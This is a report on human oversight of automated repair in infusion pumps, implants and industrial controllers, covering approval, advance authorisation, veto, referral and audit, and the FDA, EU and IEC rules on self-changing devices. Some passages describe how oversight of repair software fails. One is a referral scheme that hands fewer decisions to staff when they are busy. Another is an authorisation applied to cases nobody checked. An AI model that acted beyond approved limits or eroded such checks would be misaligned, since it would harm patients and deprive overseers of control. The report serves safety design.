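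Galois instead learns normal behaviour by monitoring the hospital's live network, which captures what staff really do, including things no manual mentions. However, a function that a ward uses once a year in an emergency may never appear during the observation period. A change that disables that function could then pass a check that defines good behaviour by observed traffic.

Extra copies of a check share its errors, just as copies of a program share its bugs, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different methods or different kinds of sensor. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo summarises Sha's 2001 analysis, which found that dividing engineers' effort among diverse versions can make a system more or less reliable, depending on how the parts fit together. A simple, dependable core that protects the critical functions matters most.

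An infusion pump could use a scale under the drug bag as a different kind of sensor. The pump's software calculates the volume delivered from the turns of its motor, while the scale measures what has left the bag, so the scale would still be accurate if a patch made the software miscount the turns. Neither can detect the wrong concentration. Detecting that would require a barcode reader that checks the label on the bag, or a nurse who reads it.

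## How can people oversee repairs they do not approve one by one?

Automatic checks can all rest on the same wrong assumption, so people need a way to catch errors the checks miss. Approving every repair is slow, and people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. People can instead set limits on repairs beforehand, step in while a repair is pending, or examine repairs afterwards.

### Five arrangements

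1. Approval of every change: nothing happens until a person agrees.
2. Advance authorisation: a person approves a class of changes beforehand, as in the FDA's predetermined change control plans (PCCPs).
3. A veto period: the device gives notice of a change and makes it after a set time unless someone objects, as in TNO's restart countdown.
4. Referral: software makes ordinary repairs itself and passes unusual cases to a person.
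5. Later audit: a person examines records of past repairs and can suspend the automation.

Asking people less often is also risky, because a request may arrive only after an irreversible step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents that use software, calls the right balance an unresolved research question. The balance also depends on the repair, as two faults in an infusion pump show.

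### A sensor that freezes at night

Suppose that at 3 a.m. a pump is giving a critically ill patient noradrenaline, a drug that keeps blood pressure up. The sensor that checks for air in the tubing stops responding, so the pump halts the infusion and sounds an alarm. A five-second reset would restore the sensor.

Noradrenaline has a half-life of two to three minutes, according to Waterson and Bedner (2019), in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms*. If the half-life is h and the interruption lasts t, the share of the drug left in the blood is:

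(1/2)^(t/h)

If a drug has a half-life of two minutes, 97% of it is left after five seconds, 50% after two minutes and 3% after ten. Nurses in *The effect of an IoT-based intelligent infusion monitoring system* took about two minutes on average to respond to infusion alarms. Waterson and Bedner, who work for a pump manufacturer, studied the logs of 1,183 European pumps and found that staff usually responded to interruptions of drugs with short half-lives within the drug's half-life, but often took much longer. Critical care pumps averaged 4.5 alarms per infusion, and the blockage alarm sounded the same whether or not the drug was urgent.

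| Arrangement | Who knows what, and when | What that person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every change | A nurse arrives after about two minutes and can check the tubing and the patient | An unsafe reset, but not the interruption |
| Advance authorisation | An engineer studied test results months ago but knows nothing about this patient; the nurse learns of the reset afterwards | The engineer can exclude situations in advance; the nurse can replace the pump if the fault returns |
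| One-minute veto period | The nurse gets a warning but is usually still on the way when the minute ends | Very little, and the patient loses a minute of treatment |
| Referral | The nurse gets a request only if the pump detects something unusual, such as air at a second sensor | A wrong reset that the pump recognises as unusual |
| Later audit | An engineer reads the log days later and sees how often the sensor froze | Further failures on this pump and others |

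Advance authorisation suits this fault best. The engineer can also require that the restored sensor detect no air in the tubing before the pump restarts. The alarm should still bring a nurse, who may notice a problem with the patient that the pump cannot measure.

### A new patch for the dosing code

Suppose repair software finds a rounding error that makes a hospital's 400 pumps deliver 1% too little at low flow rates. The error harms nobody in the short term. The software writes a patch that corrects the error and passes every test, but a patched pump delivers twice the intended dose if a nurse changes the flow rate while the pump is running on its battery.

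| Arrangement | Who knows what, and when | What that person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every change | The manufacturer's engineer has the code and test results before any pump receives the patch | Every overdose, if the engineer tests a rate change on battery power |
| Advance authorisation | The engineer approved a class of patches months ago and has never seen this one | Only errors that the engineer thought to forbid or test for |
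| 48-hour veto period | The engineer receives a notice on Friday evening, and installation begins on Sunday evening | Every overdose, if the engineer examines the patch in time and finds the flaw |
| Referral | The engineer sees the patch only if the software classifies it as unusual, and a small patch that passes every test looks ordinary | Probably nothing |
| Later audit | The engineer may learn of the flaw from an injured patient, because the pumps record the doses as correct | Further overdoses, but not the first |

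Requiring approval for the patch makes sense because the hospital can wait, although an engineer who reads only the test results would probably approve it too.

Approval adds little if the person giving it cannot judge the change. Many infusion pumps have a drug library, a list of drugs and dose limits that the hospital's pharmacists revise. Bouchard, a pharmacist who manages a drug library, writes that on most pumps the person at the bedside must activate the latest version. Purdue University's *Article on infusion pump stakeholders published in AJHP* describes a survey of 778 people, mostly nurses, in which fewer than 10% knew the steps for updating a library.

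Updates can spread slowly. In a study of three hospitals, summarised in IVTEAM's *Impact of drug library update delays on wireless IV infusion pumps*, a new drug library took at least six days to reach half the pumps and at least 15 days to reach 80%. Pumps with old limits gave no alert for two infusions of high-risk drugs, though AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended patient safety risks* reports that neither patient was harmed.

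According to *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, a committee at Parkview Health, an American hospital system, reviews requests, and staff test the new drug library in a training system before it goes to the pumps. Typically, 75% of the pumps have it within 72 hours. Differences in equipment may explain some of this speed, since pumps in storage or on ambulances take longer to update at any hospital.

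### Four questions for sorting repairs

| Question | Sensor reset | Dosing patch |
|---|---|---|
| Can the change be undone? | Yes | The code can, but an overdose cannot |
| Does it stay within tested states? | Yes | No |
| How many devices will it reach at once? | One | Up to 400 |
| Is anyone depending on the device now? | Yes, and it has already stopped | Yes, and it is working |

If a change takes a device outside its tested states or has effects that nobody could undo, a competent person should approve it before it takes effect. If a change is reversible, keeps the device within its tested states and affects only that device, advance authorisation with later audit is enough. If the same kind of change affects many devices, the authorisation should cover only a small first group, and a person should decide whether to release it to the rest. When software cannot determine which of these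 cases applies, it should refer the change to a person.

The answer to the last question mainly determines when to make the repair. Repairs to a working pump can wait until the patient no longer needs the pump or a nurse has connected another one. If the pump has already stopped, it needs immediate action, so engineers need to have authorised a reset or a safe state beforehand.

A veto period is most useful when engineers have already tested a change and the remaining doubt is about local circumstances. If a hospital plans to restart the server that supports a ward's pumps at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, staff who expect a difficult patient transfer at that hour can object without understanding the server's code.

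Other schemes use similar questions. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) lets software carry out reversible, low-impact tasks alone but requires a named person's approval and a written reason for severe or hard-to-reverse actions. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, asks how serious an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether there is time for review, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could influence the action.

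Ghanem would let software install its own patch without individual approval if the patch has passed a fixed set of tests, goes to a small group first and can be rolled back automatically. That is too permissive for a pump's dosing code, because rolling back the patch does not remove a drug from the patient. Ghanem's scheme is for software security, and he acknowledges that systems acting on the physical world, where actions often cannot be reversed, need separate treatment.

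### Urgency and plant guidance

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) helps organisations decide how quickly to install a security patch. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. The decision tree in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* also has four questions:

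- Are attackers already exploiting the weakness, or is a method public?
- How exposed is the system to attackers?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- How badly could it affect safety and the organisation's work?

The answers lead to one of four priorities: defer the patch, install it during scheduled maintenance, install it at the next opportunity, or install it immediately. A hospital would patch a pump on a restricted network during scheduled maintenance if the weakness could do serious harm but there were no known attacks and attacks would be hard to automate. If attackers began exploiting the weakness, the hospital would install the patch at the next opportunity. Only three of the tree's 72 combinations of answers lead to immediate installation, and all three involve active attacks on a system open to the internet or a similarly accessible network.

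SSVC's questions do not cover whether the patch itself is safe. A hospital could set the deadline with SSVC, then use the four sorting questions to decide who must approve the patch by then. CERT/CC accepts that an effective firewall rule can lower the priority, which may leave more time to test an urgent patch. It also defines "immediate" as pausing normal operations if necessary, which could endanger patients in a hospital. CERT/CC's *Tree customization* lets organisations set different priorities if they document them and apply them consistently.

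For plants, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* distinguishes AI that gives advice from AI that controls equipment. Staff can put an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. When AI actively updates control logic, problems can escalate before operators notice, so the guidance calls for safety thresholds, alternative sensor readings or other triggers that bring in a person. The NSA and CISA were among the agencies that issued the guidance (NSA, 2025). It is consistent with the sorting rule, under which a controller could retune itself within tested limits but an engineer should approve a rewritten control sequence.

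### Can software recognise an unusual case?

Referral depends on software detecting when it might be wrong. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, using a demonstration train-booking service, so their study is only an analogy for medical or industrial devices. They injected faults and gave the software 12 prepared repairs. For each repair, the software estimated how widely the effects would spread, whether the repair was reversible, and how much five prediction models disagreed about the result. It rejected any repair that exceeded the limit on any of these measures, and could refer the case to a person.

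| Method | Cases referred | Failed or harmful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard list of responses | 0% | 18.3% |
| Referral with a fixed threshold | 43.8% | 12.4% |
| Referral with an adaptive threshold | 36.5% | 11.2% |

The improvement may be smaller than it appears. If the last column gives shares of all cases, as the formula for the system's safety limit suggests, the adaptive version acted alone in at most 63.5% of cases, and its repairs failed or did harm in 11.2%. That would be at least 18% of the repairs it made alone, about the same share as with the standard list, so the software would have reduced bad repairs mainly by making fewer repairs.

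With the adaptive threshold, the software also refers fewer cases to staff when they are busy. The share of cases referred fell from 27.8% at a workload of 0.5 on the researchers' scale to 2.8% at 0.8. This saves staff time, but on a crowded ward it would leave more decisions to software when nurses are least able to notice a mistake. A safer pump design would keep the threshold fixed and, if nobody responds to a referral, move to a safe state or call for more staff.

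### Why a stop control needs design

People who can suspend a repair need a control that does so without making the device worse. If a pump has room for only one copy of its software, stopping an update while the pump is overwriting that copy may leave it with no complete version, old or new. The control should therefore work differently at different stages of the repair.

| Stage | What "stop" should do |
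|---|---|
| Downloading | Cancel the update |
| Overwriting the only copy | Finish writing, then keep the pump out of use until someone has checked it |
| Running a new version on trial | Return to the old version at a moment that is safe for the patient |
| Sending the update to other pumps | Start no more installations, but let those under way reach a safe point |

A half-finished update can endanger a patient with an implanted defibrillator. Abbott's defibrillators cannot deliver a shock during the three minutes they take to receive new firmware, so they cannot protect a patient who develops a dangerous heart rhythm in that time. Abbott (2018) warned doctors in a letter that an unsuccessful update could leave the device in back-up mode. A hardware fault later caused this in a few defibrillators, and a badly designed control for stopping updates could do the same.

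People can also prepare for an interruption before starting an update. Fornell (2017) reports that the FDA told clinics to print or store each patient's settings before installing Abbott's earlier pacemaker update.

A control for a whole fleet also has to work quickly. If a hospital updates 40 pumps an hour and staff need 90 minutes to notice a problem and stop the release, 60 pumps will have the bad update. Ghanem recommends practising the stop and recording how long it takes. A disconnected pump may not receive a stop command sent over the network, so pumps should need fresh permission before they start an installation.

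Suspending the automation also stops useful repairs. If an engineer disables every automatic function because of one bad patch, a frozen sensor will again stay frozen until a nurse attends to it. Separate controls for resets, setting changes and new code would avoid this. The guidance for plants similarly calls for a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation when an AI system fails.

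### Judging cases nobody has seen

The main objection to advance authorisation is that it takes the decision away from people who can see the patient. An engineer who authorises a pump reset in March does not know who will be connected to the pump in October.

Drug libraries offer a partial answer, because pharmacists use them to set dose limits for patients they will never meet. The pumps that Waterson and Bedner studied have two kinds of limit. A nurse can override a soft limit after a warning, but must enter a different dose if the first one breaks a hard limit. A manufacturer could divide automatic repairs in the same way. For example, a nurse could turn off automatic resets for an unusually fragile patient, but nobody on the ward could authorise new dosing code.

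An authorisation can also outlast the conditions that justified it. *Guarded Commits* (2026) calls this "over-broad automation", which means applying a rule to cases nobody checked. Suppose engineers authorise restarts of a pump's display because the motor runs on a separate processor. If a later model uses one processor for both, the same restart will interrupt the infusion. An authorisation should therefore name the hardware and software versions it covers and lapse when either changes. Even with these limits, engineers cannot anticipate every patient, which is one reason to authorise repairs in advance only if their worst effects are small.

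### When silence counts as consent

A veto period can become a formality, because a lack of objections may mean that someone examined the change and agreed, or that nobody opened the notice. The veto stops a harmful change only if a competent person examines it in time and catches the problem. If competent people examine half of the harmful changes in time and catch 60% of those, the veto stops only 30% of harmful changes (0.5 × 0.6).

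If a change can wait, the device should not install it until a named person has opened the evidence. This turns the veto period back into an approval step, with the delays that approval brings, so it makes sense only when waiting does little harm. For urgent changes, a second person could receive the notice if the first does not respond. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI for running networks and computer systems, lists unclear ownership as one reason human approval fails, and sending notices to a whole department makes this problem more likely.

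A record of opened notices can reveal that people are ignoring them, but not whether those who open them would recognise a bad change.

### Testing the overseers

An organisation can measure whether a reviewer catches faults by slipping a change with a known defect into the normal queue and recording whether the reviewer rejects it. The system must block that change from every real device, even if the reviewer approves it.

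The best evidence comes from airports. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied 728 baggage screeners at a European airport over four years. The scanners added pictures of weapons or bombs to about 3% of bag images, almost 1.2 million in all, and immediately showed screeners whether they had found a planted item. Screeners who did better on the planted pictures were more likely to pass the 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through.

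But screeners' scores on the planted pictures overstated how well they found real items. They detected 79% of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the planted pictures, some of which may have been unrealistically easy. Planted software faults could also overstate how well reviewers find real ones if they are all obvious mistakes, such as a missing dose limit. Old defects that a previous review missed would probably make better tests.

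Measuring one person's performance takes many tests. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted items per screener for a rough comparison between people, and more than 200 on average for decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining. An engineer who reviews 1,000 changes a year, 3% of them planted, would take more than three years to reach 100. If the engineer catches all of the first ten, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%, using the same 95% limit as the rule of three. Combining a team's results gives a manufacturer enough data sooner, but the average may hide one weak reviewer.

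The airport could not measure false alarms reliably. Device reviewers should also receive changes known to be sound, to measure how often they wrongly reject a change. Ghanem suggests comparing how often people overrule the software with how often it is known to be wrong. A reviewer who never overrules error-prone software is probably not reviewing it, but frequent disagreement would not prove the reviewer right.

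Tests like these could eventually show which of the five arrangements works best. Ghanem predicts that when there are many repairs, auditing a sample of repairs within strict limits will catch more errors than approving each one, but nobody has tested this directly. The survey of AI for networks found no study that mainly followed people over time as they oversaw a working AI agent.

### Limits on repeated repair

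A system can limit how many times it attempts a repair, then call in a person if the problem remains. *SHIELDS* (2026) describes a system that strengthens the security settings of ordinary computers. Its repair agent gets three attempts at each problem by default, because early experiments showed diminishing returns after that.

A simple calculation shows why the returns can fall so quickly. Suppose 90% of sensor freezes are passing glitches, each reset cures a glitch 95% of the time, and the other 10% come from a worn sensor that no reset can cure. After one failed reset, the chance that the sensor is worn rises from 10% to 69%:

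0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.69

After two failures it is 98%, so a third reset would mostly waste time. The pump also needs a limit on successful resets over a longer period, because a worn sensor may recover after each reset and fail again an hour later.

What a device does when it reaches its reset limit matters as much as the number. Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers permanently entered Safety Mode at the limit, and that mode did not suit every patient. An infusion pump could call a nurse after the first failed reset, while there is still time to bring a replacement. An implant can't be swapped at the bedside, so engineers have to test whether patients can live safely in its fallback mode before they let a reset counter trigger it.

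## What do regulators require before a device may change itself?

Regulators and standards bodies set conditions on how much of a device's repair a manufacturer may automate. Most of these conditions require the manufacturer to foresee a change, test it and keep a record of it. Few of the rules mention software that writes its own repairs. According to *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), US and EU regulators both designed their approval processes for a "frozen artifact", so the processes are poorly suited to a system that changes after release.

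### The FDA's change control plan

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs fresh authorisation from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, count 53,315 supplementary applications for the 1,678 devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding approval route by the end of 2024. That is about 32 per device. (The article prints an average of 3,177, which seems to have lost its decimal point.)

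Congress created another option in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. The agency had accepted a few such plans as early as 2020, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA officials explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional and that section 515C applies to every type of device.

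The detailed advice is narrower and covers only devices that use AI. It appears in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025 with the same three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards.
- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, test it and install it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
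- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the tests reduce the risks.

The protocol should require the manufacturer to abandon any change that fails its tests, unless an investigation finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. If the manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, the device is generally considered "adulterated and misbranded" by law, and the FDA can then seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

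### Automatic or manual, global or local

A plan must specify whether people take part in each change. The FDA calls a change manual if it involves human input, action, review or decisions, and automatic if software makes it alone. The agency "will consider" plans for automatic changes, and it advises manufacturers to limit what the software may alter and to discuss such plans with officials before applying.

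The plan must also distinguish global changes, which are the same on every device, from local ones, which differ between hospitals or patients. The two choices give four combinations:

| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Engineers retrain an alarm model and release it to every hospital | Engineers retrain ventilator software for the patients of one hospital |
| Automatic | A central system retrains the model, tests it and sends it to every device | Each insulin pump adapts its own model to its user |

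An error in an automatic global change could reach every patient before anyone notices. Automatic local changes limit how far an error spreads, but they produce versions that nobody has tested on other patients. The self-resetting insulin pump that Carreon-Rascon and colleagues propose would make local changes. The FDA wants manufacturers to test a retrained model on data not used to train it, but one patient supplies little data, and a rare emergency may never appear in it.

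An appendix to the guidance lists practical questions for the manufacturer: whether the update will install only when the device is idle, how someone will check that the alarms still work afterwards, whether users can decline the update, and whether there are criteria for a rollback. The FDA presents these as example elements of a protocol, so a plan doesn't have to include automatic rollback.

### A worked example

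One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is intensive-care software that reads a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a significant fall in false alarms and allows only a small loss of sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the software detects. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the ones below are invented.

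Suppose the original model detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most 3 percentage points. On 2,000 recorded emergencies, the original detects 1,800 and the retrained model 1,790, a difference of −0.5 points. To allow for chance, the manufacturer calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference d:

d ± 1.96 × √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₂(1 − s₂)/n)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sensitivities and n is the number of emergencies. For simplicity, the formula treats the two results as independent. The interval runs from −2.4 to +1.4 points. Its lower end is above −3, so the model passes this part of the test. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can update the instructions for use, tell users and install the model without asking the FDA again.

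With only 400 emergencies and the same two percentages, the interval would reach −4.7 points and the model would fail. A plan that fixes the margin but not the amount of test data can therefore lead to disputes about whether a model passes.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one. If a manufacturer compared each update only with the version before it, ten updates that each lowered sensitivity by half a percentage point could all pass, even though sensitivity fell from 90% to 85%. The third of these updates would fail if it were compared with the original.

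In a second version of the FDA's example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise that ability.

### What falls outside a plan

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan list a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test. None may alter the device's intended use. In the agency's examples, a manufacturer needs a new submission to make skin-analysis software work with a heat-sensing camera not mentioned in the plan, or to offer patients a version meant for doctors. Even a listed change falls outside the plan if the manufacturer tests it differently than agreed.

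Changing the plan generally also requires a new submission, so a medical device could not widen its own limits. TNO's highest level of autonomy, at which a system rewrites its own rules, would conflict with this requirement. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

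Repairs that write new code fit this scheme badly, because "correct whatever bugs appear" is not a specific change, and nobody can write the matching test until the bug is known. A manufacturer could describe a narrow class of repairs, such as rounding corrections that leave every dose limit unchanged. But if it can describe a fault that precisely, it can usually fix the fault before selling the device.

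### How many plans allow automatic changes?

The main published counts of predetermined change control plans do not separate automatic changes from manual ones. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had such a plan.

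Available evidence suggests that plans for automatic updates are rare. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change by themselves. One update made under a plan also involved a locked model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, retrained the model and tested the new version against the endpoints set for the original.

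The public often learns little about what a plan permits. About 10% of the 43 plans had no list of modifications in their public summaries, and 28% lacked at least one of the four elements the researchers looked for. Of the devices with a plan for notifying users, 70% used changes to labels or instructions and only 33% used a message in the device's interface, so a nurse could easily use a changed device without knowing it.

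### US patches that need no new submission

Many software repairs do not require a change control plan because the FDA does not need to review them beforehand. For devices cleared through the agency's most common route, its 2017 guidance on software changes requires no new submission if a change is made solely to strengthen security and has no other effect on the device, or if it only returns the device to its most recently cleared specification. The manufacturer must still validate and document the change.

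These exemptions make patching faster, and Congress has made some patching compulsory. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act came from the same 2022 law as section 515C. It covers "cyber devices", which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* expects to include many devices that use AI. A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that attackers could exploit. Its manufacturer must:

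- give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale;
- make patches available on a reasonably regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- supply a list of the device's software components.

Section 524B has applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023, so an older pump may not be covered until its manufacturer makes a change that needs FDA review. The section requires manufacturers to make patches available but does not require hospitals to install them, so it does little to reduce the delays in reaching devices and taking them out of use.

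The law sets no number of days for "as soon as possible", but FDA guidance from 2016 encourages manufacturers to meet fixed deadlines. When a vulnerability poses an uncontrolled risk but has caused no known serious injury or death, the agency does not intend to enforce its usual reporting rule if the manufacturer warns customers within 30 days, distributes a validated fix within 60, and belongs to an organisation that shares security information.

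### The FDA's questions about generative AI

Generative AI composes its output, such as a written answer to a patient, so nobody can list every possible output in advance. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper does not set or propose policy.

A device that uses generative AI may change because its manufacturer updates or retrains it, because the model keeps evolving, or because an outside company alters the general-purpose model the device depends on. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes possible controls that range from requiring the manufacturer only to record the change in its own quality system to requiring FDA authorisation first. Change control plans are one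 option in between.

Changes by an outside company are the hardest to control, because the device manufacturer may not know about them. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect such changes, and mentions contracts and technical controls. For example, a manufacturer could run the same test cases every night and stop using the model if its answers change. This would miss any change that doesn't affect those answers.

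The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring might include repeating the original tests at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for a decline in performance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly supports this trade, arguing that monitoring finds failures that no earlier study could predict. The firm is a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market. Its argument is reasonable for software whose mistakes a clinician can catch, but much weaker for a device that gives a drug automatically, because monitoring may detect a failure only after it has injured a patient.

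Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's quality rules require new verification after a design change, but a generative model's performance can drift without any distinct change. Lenz thinks the rules may need revising and that the proposed monitoring may require new legal powers. Lenz also notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

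Some questions bear directly on self-repair. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do part of the monitoring, and its proposed tests for AI agents include whether an agent stops for a human checkpoint before an irreversible action. An earlier presentation, *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), asked what guardrails a plan would need to limit automatic updates to generative AI for mental health. Answers may come within a year, as Taylor reports that draft advice on generative AI is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

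### Four European laws

Four EU laws cover different parts of the problem, and they apply from different dates.

| Law | Main date of application | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | 26 May 2021 | Medical devices |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Machines and their safety components |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 in the 2024 text | AI in many medical devices and some machinery |
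| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027, with reporting duties from 11 September 2026 | Most other products with digital elements |

The AI Act's date is the least certain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules to as late as 2 August 2028, and a month later it proposed that they no longer apply directly to medical devices. Manufacturers need to check the amended text before relying on the 2027 date.

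#### The AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state. The article does not require a person to approve each repair, so giving a supervisor a stop control could satisfy it if the supervisor can act in time.

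Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements, after any "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exception resembles an FDA plan but gives much less detail. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes. Carvalho and colleagues make the same criticism, and note that the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification.

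A change that nobody planned can also trigger reassessment. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists the kinds of change that can do so, including a shift from supporting a decision to making it automatically. A repair system that used to recommend resets to a technician and now performs them would have made that shift, even if its code for choosing resets stayed the same.

#### The medical device rules

Under the Medical Device Regulation, a notified body (an organisation that a government has designated to assess products) examines most higher-risk devices. The manufacturer must get that body's approval for changes that could affect the safety and performance of a certified device. The regulation has no special category for devices that learn, according to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), although its duties to monitor and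 document devices after sale are most demanding for such devices.

Under the EU guidance MDCG 2020-3, significant software changes include a new algorithm and the replacement of a user's decision with a closed loop, in which the device acts on its own readings. Security updates and corrections of errors that pose no safety risk are generally not significant. However, the guidance was written for older devices still sold under certificates that predate the current regulation. Manufacturers of newer devices have to settle whether a change is significant largely with their notified body.

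#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring changes without human review. Where applicable, products must install security updates automatically by default, but users must be able to opt out easily or postpone an update temporarily. Manufacturers must also deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, which would make each update easier to test.

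The Act exempts products covered by the medical device rules, so it does not require an insulin pump to update itself. It does cover industrial controllers. Under its introductory text, however, the duty to update automatically does not extend to products whose users would not reasonably expect it, including those in industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations, so a plant can still wait for a planned outage to install updates.

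#### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation most directly limits machines that alter themselves. The manufacturer must set the limits of a machine's safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

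The regulation requires records that would help investigators reconstruct a bad repair. A machine must identify the software it needs for safe operation and collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. It must log interventions and the safety software versions uploaded after sale, and keep the log for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines must also keep data for one year on the decisions of their software-based safety systems. If an injury comes to light after that year, investigators might know which version was running but not why it acted as it did.

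### Industrial and medical software standards

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but regulators, customers and insurers often expect manufacturers to follow them. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the three most relevant here.

#### IEC 61508-3

IEC 61508-3 covers software in safety systems such as emergency shutdowns. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the most demanding, and rates techniques for each level. The 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration" at level 1, and rates both as "not recommended" at levels 2, 3 and 4. Dynamic reconfiguration means rearranging a system's functions across its remaining parts after a fault. At levels 3 and 4, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, in which a system drops less important functions to keep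 the essential ones.

Manufacturers may still use a "not recommended" technique if they explain why during safety planning and the assessor agrees. The entry on AI predates today's repair agents. It was written for software whose rules engineers could derive from the specification and check against it, which nobody can do with a large language model. Because the standard discourages even this older, more checkable kind of AI, it gives no support for using the newer kind.

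The IEC has been preparing a third edition, and manufacturers should check its tables before relying on the 2010 ratings. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses how to use AI in safety functions but sets no requirements.

#### IEC 62304

Under IEC 62304, which covers the development and maintenance of medical device software, a manufacturer may change a controlled item of software only in response to an approved change request. It must then verify the change and keep records linking the request, the problem that prompted it and the approval. The standard does not prohibit software from writing the change, but a device that wrote and installed a patch on its own would skip the approval. A manufacturer might argue that it had approved a class of changes beforehand, although the standard's procedure is written for individual requests.

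#### IEC 62443

The IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems. Part 4-1 requires suppliers to verify that a security update fixes the intended vulnerability and does not break anything else. Under Part 2-3, a technical report on patching, suppliers check whether patches are compatible with their products, and plant owners test and schedule the patches. Part 4-2 requires embedded devices at all but the lowest security level to confirm that an update is authentic and unaltered before installing it.

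### What each kind of repair must satisfy

| Rule | Fixed-menu repair, such as a sensor reset | New-code repair, such as a patch to dosing or control software |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | The reset is part of the authorised design, so using it needs no submission | No submission if the patch only improves security or restores the cleared specification; otherwise a plan or a new submission |
| Medical Device Regulation | The notified body assesses the reset with the device | The notified body must approve the patch if it could affect safety or performance |
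| AI Act, where AI controls the repair | People must be able to oversee and stop it | The same, and the provider must reassess the system unless it planned the change or the change is insubstantial |
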